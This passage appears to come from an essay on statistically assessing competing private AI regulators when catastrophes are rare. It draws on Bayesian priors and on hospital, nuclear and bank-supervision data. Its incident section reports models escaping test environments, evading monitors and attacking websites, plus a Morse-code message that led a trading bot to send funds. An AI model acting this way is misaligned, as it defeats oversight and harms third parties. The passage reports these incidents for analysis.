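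They use the same data to argue that the decades since the Second World War don't prove the world has become more peaceful. Wars with more than 5 million casualties have come 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random and their rate hasn't changed, the chance of a gap of at least 60 years is 52%.

The exponent also determines how much of the total harm comes from the largest events. With an exponent of 0.65, events between $1 billion and $10 billion would do more than twice the total damage of events between $100 million and $1 billion, despite being much rarer. A regulator could then prevent nearly all small harms and still fail to prevent most of the damage.

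### Regulators that differ only in the tail

Comparing regulators by small harms is unreliable if they have different exponents. Suppose regulator A's clients cause two events above $10 million a year, with an exponent of 0.8, and regulator B's clients cause four, with an exponent of 1.2. Regulator A looks twice as good. But about one in 40 of A's events is a catastrophe, compared with one in 250 of B's. A's clients therefore cause about 0.05 catastrophes a year, roughly three times the 0.016 caused by B's.

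An authority that suspected this could try to estimate each regulator's exponent. The typical error in each estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. To have an 80% chance of telling an exponent of 0.8 from one of 1.2, the authority would need about 80 events from each regulator, which would take regulator A 40 years.

There are good reasons to expect regulators to differ in this way. Everyday harms such as fraud test the safeguards a developer uses all the time, but preventing a catastrophe may depend on a safeguard the developer rarely needs, such as monitoring to catch a model trying to escape. A regulator could have excellent staff for checking the first kind of safeguard and nobody who understands the second. Customers also complain and sue over everyday harms, so developers have reasons to fix them even under a lax regulator. If regulators'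 licences depended on small harms, they would move their best people to preventing those.

International terrorist attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, made up only 12% of Clauset and Woodard's data but had a heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.9 compared with 1.4 for all attacks. The power law implied a 48% chance of an international attack on the scale of 11 September, but only a 30% chance of any attack on that scale. Both figures cannot be right, because the full set includes the international attacks. Their margins of error overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, mixing a dangerous minority with thousands of less dangerous attacks seems to have hidden part of the danger, and pooling the clients of five private regulators could do the same.

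### The AI incidents on record

Several organisations already collect data on smaller AI harms. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton's roundups for August 2025 to July 2026 cover incidents 1153 to 1618, so the database grew by 466 incidents in twelve months.

That many incidents would be enough to compare five regulators if they were of the right kind, but the largest groups in the latest batch are scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), and errors in legal and other formal records (19). Extrapolating from small harms to catastrophes makes sense only if the small harms are lesser versions of the same thing, and cloning a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping is not a lesser version of a biological attack. The group closest to the harms in the FRONTIER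 Act is AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, with 11 incidents. In one, a message in Morse code reportedly caused a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

The counts also depend on where people look. Atherton became interested in fake videos around Kosovo's election, searched back through the local press, and found a cluster of incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Records pooled across countries are likely to miss similar incidents wherever nobody has searched.

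The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a much larger count. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 items in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. Software collects the items from news stories and labels them. The total includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies that label broadly. For example, when Elon Musk warned in interviews that AI might cause human extinction, the monitor logged the warning as a hazard.

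AI companies have the most relevant data, but little of it is public. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to get around a monitor. Most had caused no known harm. In the same month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports.

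Those tens of thousands partly reflect how much the companies test. Mills's sources said Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test designed so that it could not finish the task any other way. A rigorous regulator that made its clients test ten times as much would find about ten times as many incidents. An authority that compared raw totals would mistake the rigorous regulator for the lax one, and underreporting by the other regulators would make the error worse.

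To extrapolate to catastrophes, the authority would also need to know how serious each incident was. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run a tracker that uses a language model to rate every entry in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Five levels are too coarse for estimating an exponent, and people disagree about which level an incident belongs in. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

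### Several outcomes in one score

An authority could also combine different kinds of harm into one score, on the theory that a regulator that is good at preventing one kind is probably good at preventing another. This idea can be tested with data on surgery. In *Composite Measures for Rating Hospital Quality with Major Surgery*, Dimick, Staiger and colleagues rated American hospitals on five risky procedures, using records of older patients from the public insurance programme Medicare. They built the ratings from 2005 and 2006 data and checked how well the ratings predicted deaths in 2007 and 2008.

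Each hospital's score was a weighted average of its death rate for the procedure, its death rates for related procedures, and the death rate predicted from its characteristics, mainly the number of operations it performed. A component got more weight if it was closely related to deaths from the procedure and the hospital had enough patients to measure it reliably. For removal of the oesophagus, the rarest of the five procedures, a hospital's death rate for that operation got only 14% of the weight, while its death rate for colon surgery got 29%.

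The table shows how much of the real (non-random) variation in later death rates each measure explained.

| Procedure | Hospital's own past death rate | Number of operations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery bypass | 27% | 14% | 54% |
| Aortic valve replacement | 12% | 18% | 47% |
| Opening blocked heart arteries without surgery | 15% | 16% | 45% |
| Removal of pancreatic cancer | 7% | 59% | 98% |
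| Removal of oesophageal cancer | 8% | 60% | 92% |

The combined score did best for every procedure, and its advantage was largest where deaths were fewest. Hospitals in the top fifth for oesophageal surgery later lost 6.7% of their patients, compared with 14.4% in the bottom fifth. Three of the researchers, including Dimick and Staiger, had a financial stake in a company that sells hospital ratings software, but testing the scores on later years is a fair check, and many rating systems are never tested this way.

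For the two rare operations, much of the improvement came from the number of operations, which is not an outcome. Nonfatal complications did not help to explain differences in death rates for any of the five procedures, though billing records capture complications poorly and better data might have changed that. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using a regulator's record on minor harms to predict its record on catastrophes.

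A licensing authority could not use this method unchanged. Dimick and colleagues could learn the weights from a large number of hospitals because patients had died at many of them. With five regulators, the authority could not establish that regulators that do well on one harm tend to do well on another. Even if it measured performance on both harms perfectly and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to nearly 1. It would also have no catastrophes to check its predictions against. It could choose the weights by judgement, but the score would then reflect its beliefs about what prevents catastrophes more than evidence.

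### Events with a common cause

A flaw in a shared safeguard, open-source program or cloud service could cause harm under several regulators at once, but all these forms of pooling treat each additional event or record as new information.

The usual way to allow for this is to calculate an effective sample size. Suppose n records each have variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

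σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the records were independent, it would be σ²/n. Correlated records are therefore worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five records carry the information of 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more regulators hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. The figure of 0.5 is illustrative, but it is not absurd, since the errors of Gottschalk and colleagues' neural networks were even more strongly correlated.

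That formula measures the precision of an average. The loss can be smaller for a clean record, depending on where the correlation comes from. Suppose half of each regulator's catastrophe rate λ comes from shared flaws, which hit all five regulators together, and half from separate causes. The whole market then faces catastrophes at a rate of λ/2 from shared flaws and 5λ/2 from separate causes, or 3λ in total, so the five regulators provide as much exposure as three independent ones. After four clean years, the upper bound on the average rate is 3/12 = 0.25, instead of the 0.15 for five independent regulators.

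Dependence between catastrophes also distorts comparisons between regulators. A shared flaw that causes a catastrophe under every regulator adds five events to the total but gives the authority almost no evidence about which regulator is lax. If the flaw is in one developer's model, the catastrophes will be concentrated under one regulator instead. Three catastrophes under the same regulator would normally be strong evidence against it, but they are little more informative than one if a single undetected flaw caused them all. One catastrophe is weak evidence because it has to occur under some regulator, even if all are equally rigorous.

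Historians who count wars must also decide which conflicts belong to the same event. Cirillo and Taleb treat the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France as parts of one war. When they merge linked conflicts like these, the timing of large wars over the past 500 years looks random. But merging can go too far, as with the "Mongol invasions", which combine two centuries of campaigns that may never have been a single event. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any war that lasted more than 25 years, but questioned why the cutoff should be 25 years rather than 17.

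OpenAI's incidents in 2026 would be just as hard to count. According to Mills, its agents attacked Hugging Face, breached an Australian government website, tried to hack US government sites and posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users. These could be four separate failures of oversight or four results of one mistake in training. Someone would have to trace the cause of each before a licensing authority could know whether to count one failure or four against OpenAI's regulator.

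## Bayesian estimates of regulator quality

Partial pooling depends on how much weight the authority gives to each regulator's own record. The earlier example assumed a weight of 0.1, but a Bayesian model can calculate the weight. The authority starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the catastrophe rates it thinks a regulator might have, and updates it with the record. This always produces an estimate, even for a regulator with no catastrophes, but with so little data the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

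### The gamma–Poisson model

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

The number *a* is called the shape. The prior's mean is *a*/*b*, so *a* and *b* work like an imaginary earlier record of *a* catastrophes in *b* regulator-years. A larger *b* means less uncertainty in the prior.

If the authority then observes k catastrophes in T years, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

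λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution. Updating adds the number of catastrophes, k, to a and the number of years observed, T, to b, so the new mean rate is (a + k) / (b + T).

Suppose the authority chooses a = 0.5 and b = 25. The mean rate is then 0.020 catastrophes per year, or one every 50 years. After four years without a catastrophe, the mean falls to 0.5/29 = 0.017. The probability that the regulator's rate is above 0.04, the lax rate in the running example, falls from 16% to 13%.

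A second official might expect AI to become much more dangerous and choose a = 0.5 and b = 5, for a mean of one catastrophe per decade. This choice is also defensible, since no approved regulator has a record that could refute it. Suppose both officials would renew a licence only if the estimated rate is below 0.04 catastrophes per year.

| Prior | Mean rate at the start | After four clean years | After one catastrophe in four years |
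|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 25 | 0.020 | 0.017 (renew) | 0.052 (refuse) |
| a = 0.5, b = 5 | 0.100 | 0.056 (refuse) | 0.167 (refuse) |

The officials disagree about a regulator with a clean record, mostly for reasons other than that record. The second official would need to see seven and a half clean years before renewing.

The new mean is also a weighted average of the regulator's own rate, k/T, and the prior mean, a/b. The weight on the regulator's own rate is T/(b + T), which is 14% for the first official and 44% for the second. The model can therefore calculate the weight for partial pooling only after someone has chosen b.

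### Choosing a prior

An authority might try to avoid this choice by using a "noninformative" prior, which is intended to add nothing to the data. Different noninformative priors give different estimates when no catastrophe has occurred. For a Poisson rate, three common ones set b to zero and a to 1, 0.5 or 0. After four years without a catastrophe, they give estimates of 0.25, 0.125 and zero catastrophes a year.

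In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback find the same disagreement when estimating proportions, and argue that people should use what they know instead. One of their examples is a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. A uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, but it assumes, absurdly, that the new agent is as likely as not to harm more than half of all patients.

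Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate fell to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's risk.

That is a surprisingly large fall, because even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The estimate falls so far because the curve they fitted to their two judgements puts about half of its probability on risks below one in 500 million. Another curve from the same family fits both judgements equally well and gives an estimate of about 0.07%, more than three times as high. Informative priors are still better than absurd ones, but a couple of sensible judgements can leave the estimate very uncertain.

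Their other example concerns Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three's upper bound for that rate seems cautious, but it gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, lower than the 5.3% from an estimate based on medical advice as well as the data.

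A licensing authority could make a similar mistake by assuming a high catastrophe rate for rigorous regulators, to be on the safe side. A catastrophe under a lax regulator would then look more like ordinary bad luck. Winkler and colleagues recommend describing the whole distribution candidly instead of putting cautious numbers into the calculation.

### Who supplies the prior

A private regulator's staff and clients know the most about its tests, and they gain if the authority starts with an optimistic estimate. A regulator could propose a prior with a = 2 and b = 200, which has a mean rate of 0.010, and defend it with test results and the opinions of its own experts. One catastrophe in four years would then raise the estimated rate only to 0.015. The estimate would pass 0.04 only after seven catastrophes in that time.

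Such estimates can differ greatly from experience, as the nuclear industry shows. Engineers estimate the risk of a core meltdown by working out which combinations of faults could cause one and how likely each fault is. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) cites an estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, of about one meltdown per 50,000 reactor-years in the United States. Reactors worldwide had suffered ten meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 1,450.

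The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ten include early experimental reactors and safety has improved since then. But a similar gap appears elsewhere. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares two rates of major accidents for a world with 400 reactors. The rate based on past events implies one accident every 25 years, while the engineering rate implies one every 2,500 years.

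The authority could still use what regulators know by letting them argue for a low mean, while limiting how confident the prior can be. With a mean of 0.010 and b capped at 25, one catastrophe in four years would raise the estimate to 0.043, and the regulator would fail. Setting the cap also takes judgement, but the authority would make that judgement instead of the regulators.

### Estimating how much regulators differ

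Another way to reduce the influence of interested parties is to estimate the prior from the regulators' own records. A hierarchical model assumes that their rates come from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates both. In this model, a small τ means that regulators are much alike and that apparent differences between them are due to luck.

For a regulator with rate λ, the observed rate k/T varies by chance with a variance of λ/T. Averaged over all regulators, this is μ/T. True differences between regulators add another τ². The reliability of the observed rates is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences:

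reliability = τ² / (τ² + μ/T)

This is also the weight the model gives each regulator's own record. When the common distribution is a gamma, μ/τ² equals b, and the formula becomes T/(b + T).

With μ = 0.02, τ = 0.015 and four years of observation, τ² is 0.000225 and μ/T is 0.005, so the reliability is about 4%. The observed rate is 0.25 for a regulator with one catastrophe and zero for a regulator with none. Shrinkage changes these estimates to 0.030 and 0.019, which removes nearly all of the difference. Reaching a reliability of 50% would take μ/τ² = 89 years. The running example, with one lax regulator and four rigorous ones, has a mean of 0.016 and a spread of 0.012, so its reliability is slightly lower.

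These figures assume that the authority knows τ, but it can hardly estimate τ from a handful of regulators. Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) illustrates the difficulty with data on coaching programmes for an American university entrance test. Data from eight schools suggested that the spread in the programmes' effects was probably below 20 points, though larger values were hard to exclude. With only three of the schools, the model gave substantial probability to spreads above 100 points, which Gelman considered unrealistic. The data can never rule out a spread of zero either.

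The choice of prior on τ matters most when there are few groups. Gelman advised starting with a uniform prior, but using one that discourages very large values when there are fewer than about five groups. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports that he and his colleagues had moved away from uniform priors and now favoured one that falls off quickly at large values.

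Five private regulators are at the edge of that range, and their data would be far poorer than test scores. Suppose μ is known to be 0.02. If all five regulators have that rate, the chance of five clean records over four years is 67%. If their rates follow a gamma distribution with an enormous spread, τ = 0.1, the chance is 80%, because most of the regulators would then have rates close to zero. Five clean records therefore barely distinguish between these possibilities, even though the reliability is zero in the first case and 67% in the second. When a catastrophe finally happened, the authority would have no good way of knowing whether to treat it as bad luck or as strong evidence about that regulator.

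### What shrinkage did for hospitals

American hospitals have enough data to show that shrinkage can improve predictions. *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) ranked hospitals on their death rates in 2003 and 2004, with and without shrinkage, and checked which ranking better predicted deaths in the next two years. Average reliability was 0.44 for coronary bypass surgery, 0.30 for repair of the abdominal aorta and 0.25 for removal of part or all of the pancreas.

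Their example is a hospital that performs ten pancreatic operations and loses two patients (20%), when the national death rate is 5%. With a reliability of 0.15, the hospital's estimated death rate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 7%. A patient might reasonably worry about that hospital, but much less than if its true death rate were 20%.

| Operation | Later death rate in the best fifth, ranked without shrinkage | Ranked with shrinkage |
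|---|---|---|
| Removal of part or all of the pancreas | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Repair of the abdominal aorta | 4.0% | 3.2% |

For pancreatic surgery, the unadjusted best fifth contained 428 hospitals, of which 403 reported no deaths. Most of those 403 were small, and shrinkage moved all but 16 of them into the middle groups. Shrinkage did not help identify the worst hospitals, since only six of the 208 in the worst fifth moved towards the middle. It also made little difference for bypass surgery, where most hospitals had plenty of patients.

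This last result is discouraging because a licensing authority cares more about the worst regulators than the best. Shrinkage could still stop the authority from treating clean records as proof of excellence.

Critics of the method object that it favours small hospitals by assuming they are average until the data show otherwise. For many risky operations, hospitals that do fewer of them have higher death rates. *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009) therefore shrank each hospital's death rate towards the rate predicted by its number of operations. A hospital with eight deaths in 80 aortic repairs had an observed rate of 10%, a predicted rate of 4.0% and a final estimate of 4.9%.

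An authority could similarly shrink each regulator's estimated rate towards the rate it would expect from that regulator's staffing or methods. But as with a combined score for several harms, it would have to guess how these are related to the rate instead of learning it from data.

Even in medicine, many quality measures are too unreliable to rank hospitals by. *A comprehensive evaluation of statistical reliability in ACS NSQIP profiling models* found that median reliability ranged from 0.005 to 0.91 across 137 measures from an American surgical quality programme. For deaths after pancreatic surgery, no hospital's reliability reached 0.40. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the rankings between two overlapping reporting periods. True changes in quality could hardly explain that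 much movement.

### Assuming the worst

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other specialists in software reliability have developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who do not trust any complete prior. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. Of the many priors consistent with those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

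Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor begins with a probability θ that the car meets an engineering target, a death rate of at most ε per mile. The claim to test is weaker, that the death rate is at most p. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, so that the car is no better than its target. It puts the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then, very nearly,

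θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues set a target death rate for self-driving cars at a hundredth of the human rate. They then calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death for an assessor to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who began 90% confident that the cars met the target would need 69 million miles, while one who began 10% confident would need 476 million. The RAND study's figure of 275 million miles falls between the two.

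The calculation assumes a constant death rate and independent miles. It also requires a reason for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. There is no obvious comparable basis for 90% confidence in a new AI regulator.

The same formula works for regulators if years replace miles. Suppose the target is 0.01 catastrophes a year and the claim is that the rate is no higher than 0.04. An authority that starts with 50% confidence in the target can be 53% confident in the claim after four years without a catastrophe, and needs 98 such years to reach 95%. If it starts at 90%, it reaches 91% after four years and 95% after 25. The 53% matches the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation, which compared only the rates 0.01 and 0.04. That simplified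 comparison is also the worst case for this claim.

A clean record, however long, cannot justify a stronger claim than the original target. Someone who has reason to believe only that a regulator's rate is at most 0.01 cannot use a clean record to conclude that it is at most 0.005.

Accidents change the required mileage much more. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after one death, it would take 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was below about two-fifths of the human rate. With the worst prior, it would take 3.88 billion miles, even for an assessor who had begun 90% confident that the rate met this target. They imagine a company that blames its first fatal crash on "bad luck", keeps its optimistic prior and asks for more testing to prove its point. The authorities could at least use their method to calculate how much more testing to demand.

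Suppose the authority is 90% confident that a private regulator meets the target of 0.01 catastrophes a year, and allows for rates as low as one per 10,000 years. After one catastrophe in four years, the authority's worst-case confidence that the regulator's rate is at most 0.04 a year falls to 1%. This is because the worst prior assumes that a good regulator would make a catastrophe almost impossible. That assumption may be suitable for certifying a regulator as safe, but it would be unfair to use it when deciding whether to accuse one of being lax.

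Zhao and colleagues also note that, in their method, the worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another, and using it for the wrong question always makes the result too optimistic. A safety monitor in a driverless car can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, that if the data do not record which kind of failure occurred, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make the monitor look safer than the evidence warrants. A tally of AI incidents that does not separate false alarms from missed dangers could mislead an authority in the same way.

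### Evidence from before a change

Bayesian methods can also carry evidence over from an earlier version of a system, which would be useful for regulators that keep changing their tests. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99% confident needs another 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% confident needs 170 million.

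The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed for the first version because the assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met its target, but knows only that the second is probably no worse than the first. An old record therefore loses much of its value when there is even a modest chance that an update has made the system worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also finds a limit on how much old evidence can help. In its example, with 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 clean trials from the old one raised confidence only from 84% to 90%.

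An authority could ask for less evidence by granting short-term licences, an approach similar to aircraft certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that nobody can prove a new aircraft will operate safely for its whole life. Certifiers need enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

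This approach is less helpful with catastrophes as rare as those in the running example. Even the lax regulator has an 85% chance of getting through its next four years without one. An authority could therefore be fairly confident that a licence term will pass without a catastrophe and still not know whether it has licensed a good regulator.

### How far one accident moves an estimate

In the gamma–Poisson model, the effect of a single catastrophe depends on the prior's shape parameter, a. The estimate after one catastrophe is (a + 1)/a times the estimate after a clean record of the same length. One catastrophe therefore triples the estimate for the two officials with a = 0.5, but raises it by only 50% for the regulator that proposed a = 2.

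Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found a much wider range when they estimated the effect of the 2011 Fukushima accident on the rate of core meltdowns. They counted the three damaged reactors as one accident, the tenth since 1959, and compared four models.

| Model | Meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years before Fukushima | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 62 | 67 | 8% |
| Gamma–Poisson, with a prior from a 1990 engineering study | 41 | 44 | 8% |
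| Rate with a steady downward trend | 1.0 | 3.2 | about threefold |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 4.4 | 195 | 44-fold |

The first two models treat a reactor-year from the 1960s as equal to one from 2010, so after nine meltdowns, a tenth could not change the average much. The choice between two engineering priors also mattered little, because the nuclear industry had thousands of reactor-years of data. A meltdown in 2011 is more surprising under the third model, which allows for safety improvements.

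The fourth model discounts older evidence each year, with a half-life of a little over three years. By 2010, its estimate rested mostly on recent years without a meltdown, and one accident was enough to overturn it. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years were independent. They argue that Fukushima exposed problems that other plants might share, such as underestimated natural hazards and weak safety agencies. (Their abstract describes the increase as tenfold, though their calculations give 44-fold.)

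Their argument is a good reason to expect a bigger change than 8%, but the final estimate seems too high. With about 433 reactors in operation, it implies a meltdown somewhere in the world every 14 months, while the same model's estimate from a year earlier implied one every 52 years. A licensing authority would have good reasons to discount old evidence about AI regulators, but it should expect its risk estimates to swing similarly, falling too low in quiet periods and rising too high after one catastrophe.

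### Loans that hardly ever default

International banking rules known as Basel II require banks to estimate each borrower's probability of default and to include a margin of conservatism. Some groups of borrowers, such as governments and other banks, may go for years without a single default, so banks have to estimate the risk of events that have not happened.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes a method called most prudent estimation. The bank first sorts its borrowers into grades, and the method assumes that the order of the grades is correct. The best grade, A, is then no riskier than B or C. The most pessimistic assumption for A is that all three grades are equally risky, so the bank can calculate the upper bound on A's default probability from all its borrowers, none of whom has defaulted. For B it uses only the borrowers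 in B and C, and for C only those in C.

Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, with no defaults.

| Confidence level | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| 95%, with correlated defaults | 1.31% | 1.45% | 2.78% |

The bank's answer depends heavily on the confidence level it chooses. Pluto and Tasche think levels below 95% are more suitable, but the data don't determine which level to use. Correlation also matters, because one recession can push many borrowers into default together. Their calculation uses a correlation of 12% between the values of borrowers' assets, the lowest figure in the Basel II formula for companies. Even this correlation more than triples the 95% bound for grade A.

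Tasche (2013), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, suggested a Bayesian estimator with a neutral prior as a less pessimistic alternative to upper bounds. Dzidzevičiūtė (2012), in *Estimation of Default Probability for Low Default Portfolios*, compared several methods on Lithuanian credit data and judged three the most appropriate, including Pluto and Tasche's method without correlation and one by Nicholas Kiefer.

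A licensing authority could apply most prudent estimation to five private regulators with four clean years each, but it would have to rank them first. The top-ranked regulator would get the pooled upper bound of 0.15 catastrophes a year, and the bottom-ranked one would get 0.75, the bound for a single regulator's record. This fivefold difference in apparent safety comes entirely from the ranking, and reversing the order would swap the two regulators' bounds.

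## How regulators and auditors have been compared in other fields

A licensing authority could try to measure private regulators directly instead of ranking them by judgement. Researchers have done this for hospital accreditors, bank examiners, pollution auditors and ship inspectors, and in some cases they found clear differences. The studies differ mainly in how often the measured outcome occurs and in who chooses the overseer for each client.

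### Patients under different hospital accreditors

American hospitals already have something like a regulatory market. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must either hire a federally approved private accreditor or have a state agency inspect it. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the private market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined whether patients do better or worse depending on which organisation accredits or inspects their hospital. It used Medicare records of 4.24 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six operations. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the 4,400 hospitals, other private accreditors had accredited 490, and state agencies inspected the remaining 1,063. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted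 for patients' age and illnesses and for hospital size and type.

| Outcome within 30 days | All private accreditors | State agencies | Joint Commission | Other private accreditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 15.8% |

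Lam and colleagues made four comparisons between privately accredited hospitals and those inspected by state agencies, and only the gap in medical readmissions was statistically significant. The gap in medical deaths had a p-value of 3%, but the threshold was 1.25%, which is the usual 5% divided by the number of comparisons. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars against 3.2.

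A finding of no significant difference is much more informative here than it would be for two private AI regulators, because the admissions must have included at least 100,000 deaths, which makes the margins of error narrow. For surgical deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between private accreditors and state agencies ran from −0.3 to 0.3 percentage points, so a large difference is unlikely.

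Hospitals choose their accreditor, which weakens the study's comparison. The state-inspected hospitals were smaller, more rural and less likely to have an intensive care unit, and statistical adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. A good accreditor could therefore look much the same as a mediocre one that had easier hospitals.

Pellegrini (2019) objects that accreditation will not improve every aspect of quality, so studies should look at the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cites 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, also found mostly positive results, with 15 studies reporting better clinical outcomes and five reporting no benefit. But accreditation could help patients even if all accreditors were equally good, so evidence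 that it helps does not show that one accreditor is better than another.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Bank supervision allows a comparison that avoids the problem of clients choosing their overseers. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most of these banks, with 12 or 18 months between examinations. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (the best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six components, which include capital, earnings and management.

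*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to test whether state and federal examiners apply the same rules equally strictly, drawing on examinations from 1996 to 2010. The pool of banks was large, with 4,193 state-chartered banks under the FDIC and 826 under the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Because the examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, federal examiners were no more likely to arrive when a bank was in trouble. The researchers could also compare state and federal examinations of the same bank, which removed the effect of any lasting differences between banks.

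Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points after its first federal examination, and the next state examination reversed 0.05 of that. Shifts this small could not be detected in the records of a few banks. The gap was widest for the rating of management, which depends most on the examiner's discretion.

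Because a tougher examiner may not be a more accurate one, Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks. States whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to fail later. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because they also found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and a bad local economy can ruin a bank whoever examines it.

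Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital while a federal agency was in charge. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that federal examiners made banks admit to their problems. An authority that judged supervisors by how many bad loans their banks reported would have concluded that the federal agencies were worse. Similarly, a rigorous AI regulator's clients might report more incidents.

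Rotation also has drawbacks. Some banks tidied up their accounts before a federal examination, which suggests that the true difference between examiners was larger than the measured one. An AI developer that knew a strict regulator would take over next could release a doubtful model a few months early. Agarwal and colleagues also found that supervision became more lenient when alternation replaced the earlier system, in which both supervisors oversaw banks in every period.

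### Auditors whose readings someone rechecked

Agarwal and colleagues could see that two examiners disagreed but had no independent measurement to show which was right. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat included such a measurement.

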